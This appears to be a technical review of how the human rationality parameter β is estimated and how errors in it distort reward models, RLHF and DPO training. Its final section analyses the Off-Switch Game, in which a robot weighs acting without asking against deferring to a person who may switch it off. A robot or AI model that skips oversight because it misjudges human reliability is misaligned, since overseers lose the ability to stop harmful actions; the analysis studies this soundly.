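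Over 1,000 days, this program earned more than programs that asked questions on a fixed schedule and then stopped. A version that could decide when to ask but not whom usually failed to identify the best conference. But the comparison with fixed schedules is weak because those programs estimated relevance from the answers of the professor with a β of 0.01, who picks the more relevant of two papers only 51% of the time even when their relevance scores are 8 and 5.

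Freedman and colleagues estimate β by comparing annotators' log-odds on the same pair, as described earlier. They simulated annotators with βs of 0.01 and 1, and reported a mean squared error of 0.061 after 1,000 steps, which they call accurate. But that is a typical error of about 0.25, so the procedure could easily rate the first annotator, who answers almost at random, as a quarter as consistent as the second.

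### When an AI judge sets β

In the method of Horter and colleagues, mentioned earlier, a language model acts as the judge. It estimates the probability D that the annotator's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the label then gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k determines how steeply it falls. For example, with k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a label with D = 0.2 has β = 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 has β = 0.05.

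They used BRU (205 questions) and CogBias (about 29,000), two collections of questions designed to provoke biases such as the gambler's fallacy. Each question had one correct answer and one biased answer. The researchers generated the preference labels themselves, and by default these favored the biased answer three to one, as described earlier. They trained a reward model on these labels and then trained a language model to score well on it.

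A short calculation shows what β has to do here. Let g be the reward of the correct answer minus that of the biased one, and suppose labels for the correct answer get β₁ and labels for the biased answer get β₂. At g = 0, the slope of the log-likelihood for one correct and three biased labels is

(β₁ − 3β₂)/2.

The fitted reward favours the correct answer only if this is positive, so β₂ has to be less than a third of β₁. If five out of six labels are biased, β₂ has to be less than a fifth of β₁.

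The table shows the trained language model's accuracy on CogBias. Before this training, its accuracy was 42.4%.

| Biased labels for each correct label | β = 1 for every label | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With the default labels, other fixed values of β and randomly assigned values did no better than a β of 1. On BRU, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for fixed values. That was 8 percentage points better than the untrained model, but the test had only 21 questions, so the improvement could be due to chance.

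The results depended heavily on whether the judge could detect the bias. On CogBias, accuracy improved by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types that it detected less than 55% of the time.

The values of β in this method are weights that express how much the judge trusts each answer, not estimates of noise. In the logit rule, β describes a person facing a choice, so it has to be the same whichever answer they pick. Here it depends on the answer. If the correct answer is better by 2 and the two values of β are 0.95 and 0.05, the formula gives the correct answer a probability of 87% and the biased answer a probability of 48%, which add up to 135%.

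Estimating β from the labels would have had the opposite effect. If most annotators fall for the gambler's fallacy, the few who don't will disagree with them, and estimating rewards and β jointly will make those few look unreliable. To get the right answer, Horter and colleagues had to use outside knowledge of what counts as a bias. Some came from the judge and some from correct answers, which they used to choose k and θ and to reverse the judge's verdict on the types of bias it usually got wrong.

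That outside view is justified for questions about probability, because the gambler's fallacy is a mistake whatever people prefer. It is harder to justify when an annotator prefers a reassuring answer to a blunt one, because the annotator might consider reassurance good manners even if a judge would call the preference a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long shown that people choose less rationally. A fair test would be to show real annotators the judge's objection and ask them to choose again. If they usually changed their minds, the lower β would reflect their own considered preferences.

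### Disagreement that looks like noise

Suppose 60% of people firmly prefer a detailed answer and 40% firmly prefer a brief one. A pooled logit model fits this split as a weak preference shared by everyone.

Giving each annotator their own β can make this worse. If every comparison involves the same choice between detail and brevity, the best fit follows the majority and gives the minority a β of zero, so their labels no longer affect the reward. Liu, Lu and Sun also allow β to be negative and suggest that annotators with a negative β may be adversarial, although the minority in this example just wants shorter answers. In RGPO, the minority's reliability scores would fall to zero, and a 60–40 split would count as perfect agreement.

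More labels help only if some of them come from the same people. The table compares this population with one where everyone chooses the detailed answer 60% of the time.

| Two labels that the investigator compares | Agreement if everyone is unsure | Agreement if people firmly disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Same pair, different people | 52% | 52% |
| Same pair, same person | 52% | 100% |
| Different pairs with the same trade-off, same person | 52% | 100% |

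Having many annotators label the same pair isn't enough to distinguish noise from disagreement on that pair. An investigator can separate the two by asking the same person the same question more than once. Without repeats, the investigator can still do so by tracking which annotator gave each label, as long as they know which pairs involve the same trade-off or can learn it from the data.

Most real cases will be a mixture. Let pⱼ be the probability that person j picks the detailed answer, with an average of p̄ and a variance of V across people. Two labels from different people agree with probability p̄² + (1 − p̄)², and two independent labels from the same person agree with probability p̄² + (1 − p̄)² + 2V. Subtracting one from the other gives

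V = (agreement within people − agreement between people) / 2.

If the same person agrees with themselves 80% of the time and different people agree 52% of the time, then V, the variance between people in their probability of choosing a given output, is 0.14. When the average probability p̄ is 60%, V can be at most 0.24, so stable differences between people account for 58% of the variation in labels and inconsistency accounts for the other 42%. If people remember their earlier answers, the share attributed to stable differences will be too high.

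Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed in 2023, works without annotator identities. It gives each answer a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single number. In a simple version, each answer has an average reward m and a spread s, and

P(A over B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)).

Suppose B beats C 90% of the time, and 60% of people think A is the best of the three while the rest think it is the worst. A then beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time. A logit model that fits the results for B against C and A against B would predict that A beats C 93% of the time. If the distributional model gives A 20 times the spread of the others, it predicts that A beats B 60% of the time and C 63% of the time. The large spread shows that A divides people, so a developer could then prefer an answer that fewer people dislike.

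But Thurstone used the same model for specimens that vary in how hard they are to judge, so a large spread could instead mean that everyone finds A hard to evaluate. Anonymous labels aren't enough to tell which is true. A model of the whole population also can't be used to choose individual annotators, as Freedman and colleagues point out.

A model that uses annotators' identities or background information can let the reward vary between people. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a personalised model by Lee and colleagues in which the reward is vᵀΘφ. Here v describes the annotator, φ describes the answer, and the matrix Θ determines how much each kind of person values each feature. According to the survey, a developer then has to decide whether to estimate an average reward, one for each group, one for each person, or a compromise acceptable to everyone. A system with information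 about its user's tastes can give detailed answers to some people and brief answers to others. If it has to give everyone the same answer, someone must decide how to weigh the preferences of the 60% against those of the 40%, and measuring β more precisely won't help with that.

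## How a wrong estimate changes the inferred reward

If the learned reward can take any scale, assuming the wrong β changes the size of the rewards but not their order. If the scale is fixed, the wrong β can change which reward fits best and produce far too much confidence in the result.

### When the reward can take any scale

Suppose people choose by the logit rule with some true β, and a designer fits a reward model using an assumed β. With enough comparisons, the fitted model reproduces people's choice probabilities. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) shows that the two sets of probabilities agree on every pair only if the gaps inside the formula also agree on every pair. Therefore

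β(assumed) × learned gap = β(true) × true gap,

and, up to a constant added to every reward,

learned reward = (β(true) / β(assumed)) × true reward.

Suppose three answers are worth 3, 2 and 0 to a person with a β of 0.5. A designer who assumes a β of 1 learns rewards of 1.5, 1 and 0. One who assumes a β of 0.1 learns 15, 10 and 0. Both get the ranking right and predict the same choices. In small samples the learned rewards also contain sampling error, but changing the assumed β still just rescales them, because the likelihood depends only on the product of β and the reward.

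Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this result to people who act over many steps and choose each action by the logit rule according to its long-run value. A wrong β still leaves the ranking of all possible policies intact. This holds even if the true β depends on what the person wants, as long as it is the same for all their choices. They also prove that for any other departure from the logit model, the learned ranking is wrong for at least one reward.

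The scale matters when someone compares the learned reward with another quantity. Suppose the answer worth 3 costs 2 to produce, in the same units. It is worth producing, but a designer who estimates its reward at 1.5 would reject it. RLHF makes another such comparison when it weighs the learned reward against the KL penalty, which the next section discusses.

### When the scale is fixed

Recall the annotator whose reward for an answer is its accuracy plus w times its brevity, with a β of 2 and a w of 0.5. Counting accuracy at exactly 1 fixes the scale. When one answer is a unit more accurate and a unit less brief, the annotator chooses it with log-odds of 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. A designer who assumes some other β has to explain the same log-odds with a different w:

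1 − w = 1 / β(assumed).

| Assumed β | Inferred w | Predicted choice of the more accurate answer when both are equally brief (actual: 88%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 62% |
| 1 | 0 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 98% |

Assuming a β of 1 makes brevity seem worthless, and assuming 0.5 makes it seem like a fault. Assuming 4 gives brevity too much weight, so the model wrongly prefers an answer that is 1.5 units briefer but one unit less accurate. More labels would not help, but the mistake can be detected from the predictions for equally brief answers in the last column, which are clearly wrong.

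The ranking guarantee from Skalse and Abate does not cover this case, because it requires the assumed model to be able to reproduce the observed behaviour, and a model with a fixed reward scale and the wrong β usually cannot. They write that restricting the set of rewards barely affects their results, but their examples, such as rewards that are weighted sums of features, still allow any scale.

A wrong β also distorts confidence in the inferred reward. Suppose two candidate rewards are initially equally likely. Under the first, A is better than B by 1, and under the second, B is better than A by 1. If a person chooses A six times out of ten, the odds in favour of the first candidate are exp(2β) to 1. Its probability is therefore 73% with an assumed β of 0.5 and 99.995% with an assumed β of 5. If the person's true β is 0.5, they will choose the worse option at least six times out of ten in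 about 13% of such experiments. In those cases, an assumed β of 5 would give the wrong reward a probability of at least 99.995%.

### A test with known rewards

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) compared a β fitted to each person's behaviour with a default of 1. The main experiments used a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles with a goal in one corner. The reward assigned a value to each of four colours, which the program had to infer using a set of 1,000 candidate rewards. The squares of the four values always added up to 1, which fixed the reward's scale.

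The learner used three kinds of feedback. In a demonstration, the person steers through the grid. In a comparison, they pick the better of two routes, and in an emergency stop, they decide when to halt a robot on a planned route. The logit rule describes the person's choice in all three, but the set of options differs.

To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people four randomly chosen calibration rewards, which were also given to the program, and collected feedback five times for each. The program then inferred an unknown reward from five pieces of feedback. The researchers measured the result by regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that is lost by acting on the inferred reward.

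For simulated people who followed the logit rule, the fitted β did about as well as the true one. The default β did much worse when people were noisier than it implied, but regret hardly rose when they were more consistent.

The researchers also simulated three biases that the logit rule does not describe. Myopic people give too little weight to later rewards, people with an extremal bias care mostly about the best moment of an experience, and optimists overestimate the chance of good outcomes (pessimists underestimate it). With demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for myopia and the extremal bias but not for optimism. For people who were both myopic and extremal, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 when the program used the exact biases.

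Fitting β cannot identify the right reward when a bias makes all the candidate rewards explain a person's behavior about equally well. Extreme short-sightedness and strong optimism both have this effect. The β that fits an optimist under one reward also tends not to fit under another.

In a user study, seven people aged 21 to 58 then each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding if the person pressed nothing. Comparisons were easy because they had no time limit and showed how long each route spent on each colour. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth, which gave 35 trials.

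| Feedback in the user study | Did the fitted β beat the default of 1? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Yes | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No clear difference | 0.34 |
| Program chooses between the two | Yes | 0.0001 |

The p-values may overstate the evidence, because the 35 trials came from only seven people and trials by the same person are not independent. The participants also saw the reward on screen, so the study measured how well people pursue a goal they have been given, which may differ from how consistently they judge what they themselves want.

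### Is it safer to guess low?

Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who cannot estimate β well to err on the low side. They support this with three propositions, which need some qualification.

Their first proposition is that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is a best fit for any assumed β, so assuming too low a β does no harm. The proof fails because a reward with a wider gap between the options can fit better. Suppose the person values accuracy at 0.8 and brevity at 0.6, and chooses an answer that is one unit more accurate over one that is one unit briefer. The true gap is 0.2, so with an assumed β of 1 the true reward gives this choice a probability of 55%. A reward of 0.71 for accuracy and −0.71 for brevity gives it 80%. Both reward vectors have the same length, so the claim is false even when the scale is fixed.

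The next proposition is that a program becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. The proof compares a β of zero, where choices give no information about the reward, with an infinite β, where one choice rules out every reward that ranks another option higher. Confidence need not rise steadily in between. In the earlier example where A is better by either 0.5 or 3, with an assumed β of 1, a choice of A raises the probability of the larger gap to 60%, but with a very high β the probability stays at 50%. The proposition is a good guide when the candidate rewards rank the options differently, as in the example with six choices out of ten.

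The last proposition explains most of the harm from overestimating β. Under the true reward, the probability of a mistaken choice falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the two options differ in reward by 1, that probability is 27% at a β of 1, 0.7% at 5 and 0.005% at 10. A few mistakes can therefore rule out the true reward in favour of one under which the mistaken choices were correct.

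The simulations support the advice to guess low better than the proofs do. With myopic demonstrations, a default of 5 did worse than a default of 1, and a default of 0.5 came closer to the fitted β. When the default was too low, regret barely changed, but the inferred values were further from the true ones.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to different rewards producing the same behaviour. For comparisons, there is also a mathematical reason. They judged the program by the average of all the candidate rewards, weighted by probability. When the assumed β is low, the candidates have similar probabilities, so the average is close to zero, but it still points from the features people rejected towards those they chose. An agent that only needs to find the best route can use a reward that points in the right direction, even if its length is wrong.

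The advice to guess low can fail when the direction depends on β. In the example with accuracy and brevity, halving the assumed β moved w by 0.5, while doubling it moved w by 0.25. Guessing low mainly protects against inferring too much from a few choices, but the designer in that example had plenty of labels, so a few mistakes could not mislead the fit. The weight on accuracy also could not shrink to compensate for the wrong β.

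This asymmetry disappears when the scale of the rewards is not fixed. Overestimating β by a factor of five makes every learned reward five times smaller, and underestimating it by the same factor does the opposite. The ranking stays the same either way. Mistaken choices do no extra damage when β is too high, because the smaller gaps between rewards offset it. Kaufmann and colleagues cite the study as evidence that estimating β can improve reward learning, but in a standard RLHF reward model, with one β and no fixed scale, that improvement cannot come from a better ranking.

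### One β for people and feedback that differ

A free scale does not provide this protection if β differs between annotators. Suppose a careful annotator with a β of 3 compares A with B, and a careless one with a β of 0.5 compares C with B. A is truly better than B by 0.5, and C is better than B by 1. The log-odds are 1.5 for A over B and 0.5 for C over B. A designer who assumes a β of 1 for both annotators concludes that A is better than C, although C is actually better. Giving both annotators the same mix of pairs avoids this reversal but still leaves the homogeneity bias, which compresses large gaps more than small ones.

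With few labels, sharing one β also gives careless annotators too much influence. Suppose again that either A is better by 1 or B is, and the careful annotator picks A while two careless ones pick B. Their labels contribute 3 to the log-odds for A and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 against, so the probability that A is better is 88%. Any shared β gives the three labels equal weight and so favours B. At a β of 0.9, about what the pooled fit gave for an equal mix of these two types, the probability that A is better falls to 29%.

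The same happens when one person gives several kinds of feedback. In one simulation, Ghosal and colleagues set β to 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons. With a default of 1, the program gives demonstrations ten times too much weight and comparisons ten times too little. The program also chose which kind of feedback to request. The default led it to request the wrong kind, so using the correct β for that choice made a large difference. In another simulation, the default was too high for every kind of feedback, and demonstrations were the most reliable. Even with the default, the program mostly requested demonstrations, and the main damage came from misinterpreting them.

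Even when β is the same for all feedback, which kind is most informative depends on how noisy people are. The program learned more from demonstrations than from comparisons when people were consistent, but less when they were noisy. A demonstrator chooses among many routes, most of which reveal little about the reward, and a noisy person often takes one of those. A well-chosen comparison excludes those routes. Designers who always start with demonstrations and add comparisons later may therefore be using the less informative kind first.

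### Unanimous labels have no finite reward

The scale formula assumes that people sometimes disagree with themselves or each other. If all n labels on a pair favour A, the log-likelihood is

−n ln(1 + exp(−β × gap)),

which keeps rising towards zero as the gap grows. No finite gap is best, for the same reason that a perfect record in a calibration task has no finite β. But here it is the reward that grows without limit, whatever β the designer assumes.

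Unanimous labels are common and are weak evidence about the reward gap. In RLHF, many pairs have only one label, which is unanimous by definition. If three annotators each independently pick the better answer 75% of the time, they will all agree on 44% of pairs, and on about one in 28 of those they will all be wrong. An unrestricted model would push the estimated gap towards infinity on every unanimous pair, and in the wrong direction on the pairs where the annotators are wrong.

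A reward model scores similar answers similarly, so conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the gaps between its scores. A large model may still fit many pairs separately. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes the drift of predicted preferences towards 100% as a common failure of Bradley-Terry training. When this drift occurs, the final size of the gaps depends partly on when training stops.

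Designers can limit the gaps with regularisation, meaning a penalty on extreme estimates. Hong, Tang and Wang have their model predict a distribution for each preference probability and penalise it for departing from a uniform one. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the best gap in log-odds for a pair is

ln(1 + 1/λ).

They tried λ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and divided each by the number of example comparisons shown to the model. With one example, the model would ideally predict that people prefer the chosen answer 92%, 75% or 67% of the time, respectively. The formula contains nothing about the annotator, so a careful person and a careless one get the same gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Using λ prevents extreme scores, but the size of the gap then depends on the designer's choice of λ.

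A more familiar penalty is proportional to the square of the gap. The table shows the gap that results from a penalty of 0.05 × gap², for a pair with one label and for a pair with 100 labels, 75 of them in favour of A.

| Assumed β | Gap from one label | Gap from 75 labels out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.57 | 2.15 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.55 |

With 100 labels, the scale formula holds almost exactly, and quadrupling the assumed β cuts the gap to about a quarter. With one label, the gap falls by only 16%, because the penalty mostly determines its size. Changing β can also change the ranking. If the pair with one label compares A with C and the pair with 100 labels compares B with C, the model ranks B above A at an assumed β of 0.5 but A above B at 2. A regularised reward model therefore lies between a free scale and a fixed one, and β matters more where labels are scarce.

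*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) analyses another remedy, which clips each reward difference to a fixed range so that widening a gap beyond it does not improve the fit. Clipping does no harm if the true differences, in the units implied by the assumed β, lie within the range. If the assumed β is too low, those differences become larger and some may fall outside it.

Comparing answers that are fairly close in reward also helps. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends this because, when one answer is almost certain to be preferred, a small error in the estimated probability causes a large error in the inferred reward gap. Estimating 99.9% instead of 99% raises the log-odds from 4.6 to 6.9, while estimating 51.9% instead of 51% raises them by only 0.04.

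### When the error model has the wrong form

People may not follow the logit rule at any β, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a pessimistic result and an optimistic one.

The pessimistic theorem concerns continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any recorded set of actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model, yet the squared error in their inferred reward is more than half its maximum possible value. The proof gives this person a strong tendency to choose exactly the recorded actions. This tendency covers such narrow ranges of actions that it hardly changes their overall behaviour, but the program infers the reward from the recorded actions alone. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan consider it unlikely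 in practice that a person's departures from the model would coincide with the recorded actions in this way.

Their optimistic theorem says that, under certain conditions,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model.

The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood peaks around the best reward. If c stays the same, doubling the accuracy of the human model halves the bound. The main condition is that the peak is never too flat. This usually means that once an action becomes less attractive as some value rises, it does not become more attractive again as that value keeps rising. In a logit comparison, the curvature is β²Δ²p(1 − p), where Δ is the difference in features and p is the probability of choosing one of the options. The curvature approaches zero as choices become certain, so the guarantee is weakest for nearly unanimous labels.

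In their simulations, which included a grid and a game about landing a spacecraft, the reward error grew with the error in the model, without sudden jumps. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, many of whom crashed because they misjudged gravity. They trained a program to imitate these players, and the inferred reward improved as they moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. This evidence is encouraging, but it is limited because the steps were bound to end at the right model, and a researcher improving a model in practice has no such steps to follow.

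Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that the optimistic theorem assumes a single best-fitting reward, which seldom exists, and that squared distance is a poor measure of error. The squared distance between a reward and its double can be large even though both lead to the same decisions, while two tiny rewards can be close together and rank everything in opposite ways. Their own measure removes differences that do not affect decisions. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in exactly opposite ways.

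By this measure, a wrong β causes no error. But if the designer is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, or about how actions affect the world, the error can reach at least 0.5. For example, a reward function might give 990 for entering a room and −1,000 for leaving it one step later. If the person values a reward one step later at 99% of an immediate one, the two terms cancel and do not affect behaviour. At 98%, they add up to 10, which could outweigh a real preference worth 1. A designer who assumes 99% cannot tell from behaviour whether the reward function includes such terms.

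Skalse and Abate also prove that no smooth model of behaviour guarantees a small error in the inferred reward when people deviate from the model slightly. Someone who barely prefers A to B behaves almost exactly like someone who barely prefers B to A, so a minor deviation can reverse the inferred ranking. Their measure counts this reversal as a complete failure, although a nearly indifferent person loses little from it.

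Both groups' theorems can be true because they concern different questions. Skalse and Abate consider the least favourable reward, and acknowledge that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid their negative results. The myopia simulated in Ghosal's study is an error about discounting, and fitting β still removed much of the regret when the myopia was not extreme. Comparing two finished answers involves no discounting between steps, so errors about discounting mostly affect learning from demonstrations. A preference for long answers is a more relevant error in RLHF, and the logit rule cannot correct it at any β.

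### When irrational behaviour is more informative

A designer who knows how people err can use their mistakes to infer rewards. Chan and colleagues, whose simulations showed the benefit of moderate logit noise, prove this with two options, one worth nothing and the other worth 1, 2, 3 or more. A perfect chooser always takes the valuable option, so the choices don't show how much it is worth. Someone with a β of 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3. The proof assumes that the program sees these probabilities exactly. In practice, telling a value of 5 from a value of 6 would take well over a thousand choices, since the probabilities are 99.3% and 99.8%.

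Systematic biases can make choices even more informative about the reward than noise does. In the simulated decision problems, optimism at a suitable strength was the most informative, followed by a tendency to treat all outcomes of an action as nearly equally likely, and then by logit noise. Of the biases tested, only a distorted perception of gains and losses was never more informative than perfect rationality.

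In a driving simulation, for example, a car has to merge into a lane between two others, and a program must infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead merge in much the same way whatever their weight, so their behaviour provides almost no information about it. Drivers who plan only three steps ahead leave the road to overtake if they care enough about speed, so their behaviour provides half the information needed to identify the weight.

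These gains depend on having roughly the right model. Chan and colleagues warned against treating biased people as merely noisy, while Ghosal and colleagues found that the logit rule helps even with biased people. These results seem to conflict, but Chan and colleagues assumed a β of 10, while Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to each person. A bias that the rule cannot explain usually lowers the fitted β, so the program draws weaker conclusions from the choices it misreads. Chan and colleagues also found that modeling the right kind of bias often worked better than the logit rule with a β of 10, even if the assumed strength was wrong. Modeling one form of short-sightedness as another also worked better than that rule.

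Finding the right kind of bias, like finding β, requires evidence from outside the choices used to infer the reward. Skalse and Abate cite Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to learn both a person's reward and their way of choosing from the same behaviour. A calibration task with known rewards can supply some of the outside evidence, because it shows which mistakes people make as well as how many.

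## How a wrong estimate changes the policy trained on that reward

RLHF weighs the learned rewards against a KL penalty, so a wrong β that changes the size of those rewards also changes how far training moves the model from its reference policy.

### A larger reward acts like a smaller penalty

Suppose the learned reward is c times the true one. Training then maximises

c × average true reward − τ × KL = c × (average true reward − (τ/c) × KL).

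Multiplying an objective by a positive constant does not change which policy is best, so inflating the reward by c has the same effect as dividing the penalty by c. By the scale formula, c is the true β divided by the assumed one. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(c × true reward / τ).

The table applies this formula to three cases with τ = 0.5. In the first two, one answer is truly better than the other by 1. In the third, the reference policy gives an odd answer once in 1,000 times, and the reward model wrongly scores it 2 points above the usual answer.

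| Scale of the learned reward | Better answer, 50% likely before training | Better answer, 10% likely before training | Overrated odd answer, 0.1% likely before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the correct scale | 73% | 23% | 0.7% |
| Correct | 88% | 45% | 5% |
| Three times the correct scale | 99.8% | 98% | 99.4% |

Halving the scale loses some of the improvement. Tripling it makes the model choose the better answer more often, but also makes a rare flaw its normal behaviour, a change the penalty is supposed to prevent.

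*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update in which the reference policy is the prior and exp(r/τ) is the strength of the evidence, so tripling the reward amounts to counting the same evidence three times. The paper adds that practical training algorithms only approximate this ideal policy.

When developers assume a β of 1, the learned reward gap between two answers equals the log-odds of the annotators' choices. Training divides this gap by τ, which raises the odds to the power 1/τ. Suppose annotators pick the better of two answers 75% of the time, at odds of 3 to 1, and the reference policy gives both equally often. With τ = 1, the trained model also gives the better answer 75% of the time. With τ = 0.5, the odds become 9 to 1, or 90%. A developer who switches to less consistent annotators and keeps the same τ will therefore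 get a model that gives the better answer less often, even with unlimited labels.

### The same scale in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, but the same ambiguity appears in its training formula. The method solves the formula for the best policy to find the reward that would justify it:

r(answer) = τ ln(trained probability / reference probability) + constant.

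The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. Let G be the amount by which training raises the log-odds of giving A instead of B. The logit rule then becomes

log-odds that a person chooses A over B = β × τ × G.

*FestDPO* (2026) goes through this derivation and concludes that DPO and reward maximisation with a KL penalty have the same best policy under the Bradley-Terry model.

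DPO uses a single coefficient in place of β × τ. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) describes this coefficient as the KL weight (τ) divided by the scale of the annotators' noise (1/β), which is the same product. A developer who sets it to 0.5 and treats it as τ is assuming that β is 1. Suppose two answers are equally likely before training and their true rewards differ by 1. If β is 1, then 0.5 × G = 1, where G is the log-odds of the better answer after training. G is therefore 2, and the model gives the better answer 88% of the time. If β is actually 0.5, G is 1 and the figure is 73%. If β is 3, G is 6 and the figure is 99.8%. These results match those with a reward model. To get 88% when β is 0.5, the developer would have to lower the coefficient to 0.25.

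The calculation assumes enough labels to show how often people choose each answer, since unanimous labels put no limit on G.

### Why the scale may not matter

Developers rarely calculate τ from a theory of human choice. They try several values and keep the one that gives the best results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says people in practice tune DPO's coefficient to control stability and the strength of alignment. If the learned reward is three times too large, the best τ will also be three times larger, and the final policy will be the same. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that varying the strength of the reward traces out the best available trade-offs between reward and KL divergence. A wrong β only changes which value of τ produces each trade-off.

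Other common practices remove the effect of the reward's scale. A developer can set a limit on the KL divergence instead of penalising it, and the policy that maximises a reward within the limit also maximises three times that reward. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that every policy trained with a penalty is also the best policy under some limit. Developers can also divide rewards by their standard deviation, which *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a rescaling of the penalty. Inflating a reward inflates its standard deviation by the same factor, so the error cancels. Best-of-N selection uses only the ranking of the answers, so the scale of their rewards has no effect.

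Tuning the penalty weight τ can correct for a wrong β when there is one reward and one β. But tuning needs a measure of success other than the learned reward, such as new human judgments of the trained model, and a single τ can correct only a single scale. Suppose annotators have a β of 2 when judging code and 0.5 when judging poetry, and the developer assumes 1 for both. With τ = 0.5 and a true reward difference of 1, the model gives the better code 98% of the time and the better poem 73% of the time. Reaching 88% on both would take a τ of 1 for code and 0.25 for poetry. Best-of-N selection avoids this problem because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

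### When rewards are added together

Adding rewards with different scales can produce a wrong ranking, which tuning τ cannot fix. Suppose a developer trains one reward model on helpfulness labels and another on safety labels, then adds their scores. If annotators have a β of 2 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, but the developer assumes 1 for both, helpfulness scores will be twice their proper size and safety scores half. An answer whose true rewards are +1 for helpfulness and −1.5 for safety should score −0.5 in total, but it scores 2 − 0.75 = +1.25.

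If the alternative is a refusal worth 0 on both counts, best-of-N selection will pick the unsafe answer. With τ = 0.5 and both answers equally likely before training, the trained model gives the unsafe one 92% of the time instead of 27%. Lowering τ increases the 92% figure, and raising τ can only bring it down towards 50%.

Multiplying the safety score by 4, the ratio of the two βs, would restore the right order. The developer can't find this number from the two sets of labels separately, because neither set determines the scale of its reward. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation removes both βs, but assumes that a typical difference in safety matters as much as a typical difference in helpfulness. Asking people to choose between safer answers and more helpful ones would be better. The point at which they choose each equally often shows how much helpfulness makes up for a loss of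 safety, and this point doesn't depend on how consistent their choices are.

Averaging rewards across people causes the same problem if each person has a separate reward model. Suppose one user with a β of 2 prefers A by 1, and another with a β of 0.5 prefers B by 2. B is better on average by 0.5. If the developer assumes a β of 1 for both, the first user's learned preference is 2 for A and the second's is 1 for B, so A looks better on average by 0.5. The more consistent user gets four times the weight of the other, regardless of how much either of them cares.

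### Deciding whether to ask a person

A machine may also use what it has learned about people's preferences to decide whether to act alone or ask first. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. The person then allows it with probability q = 1/(1 + exp(−βU)) and otherwise switches the robot off. (The paper uses β for the temperature.) If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, asking beats the best alternative by

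v × average of βq(1 − q) − |m| × probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess.

The gain comes from the link between the person's answer and U. This link is stronger when the robot is uncertain and the person is consistent. The loss is what the robot would expect to lose if people overruled it at random.

A simpler case shows what a wrong β does. Suppose U is either +2 or −2, and the robot is 80% sure that it is +2. Acting at once is worth 1.2 on average. If the person judges correctly with probability a, asking is worth

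0.8 × 2a − 0.2 × 2(1 − a) = 2a − 0.4,

which exceeds 1.2 only if a is above 80%. The robot should therefore ask only if the person is more reliable than its own belief, which here requires a β above 0.69.

| True β | Assumed β | What the robot does | Average value | Value of the right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | Acts without asking | 1.20 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 2 | Asks | 1.06 | 1.20 |

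Underestimating β does more harm in this example, letting the harmful action go ahead in 20% of cases instead of 0.4%. Ghosal and colleagues advised the opposite, guessing low, but they were considering how to infer a reward, not how to decide whom to trust.

The effect changes if the robot formed its belief by watching the same person. Assuming a higher β then makes the person look more reliable, but also makes the robot more certain about what it has already learned from them. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the action is good and sees the person choose in favour of it. After one such choice, the robot's confidence that the action is good equals the probability it assigns to the person choosing correctly, so it is indifferent between acting and asking again. After two, it should act without asking, whatever β it assumes.

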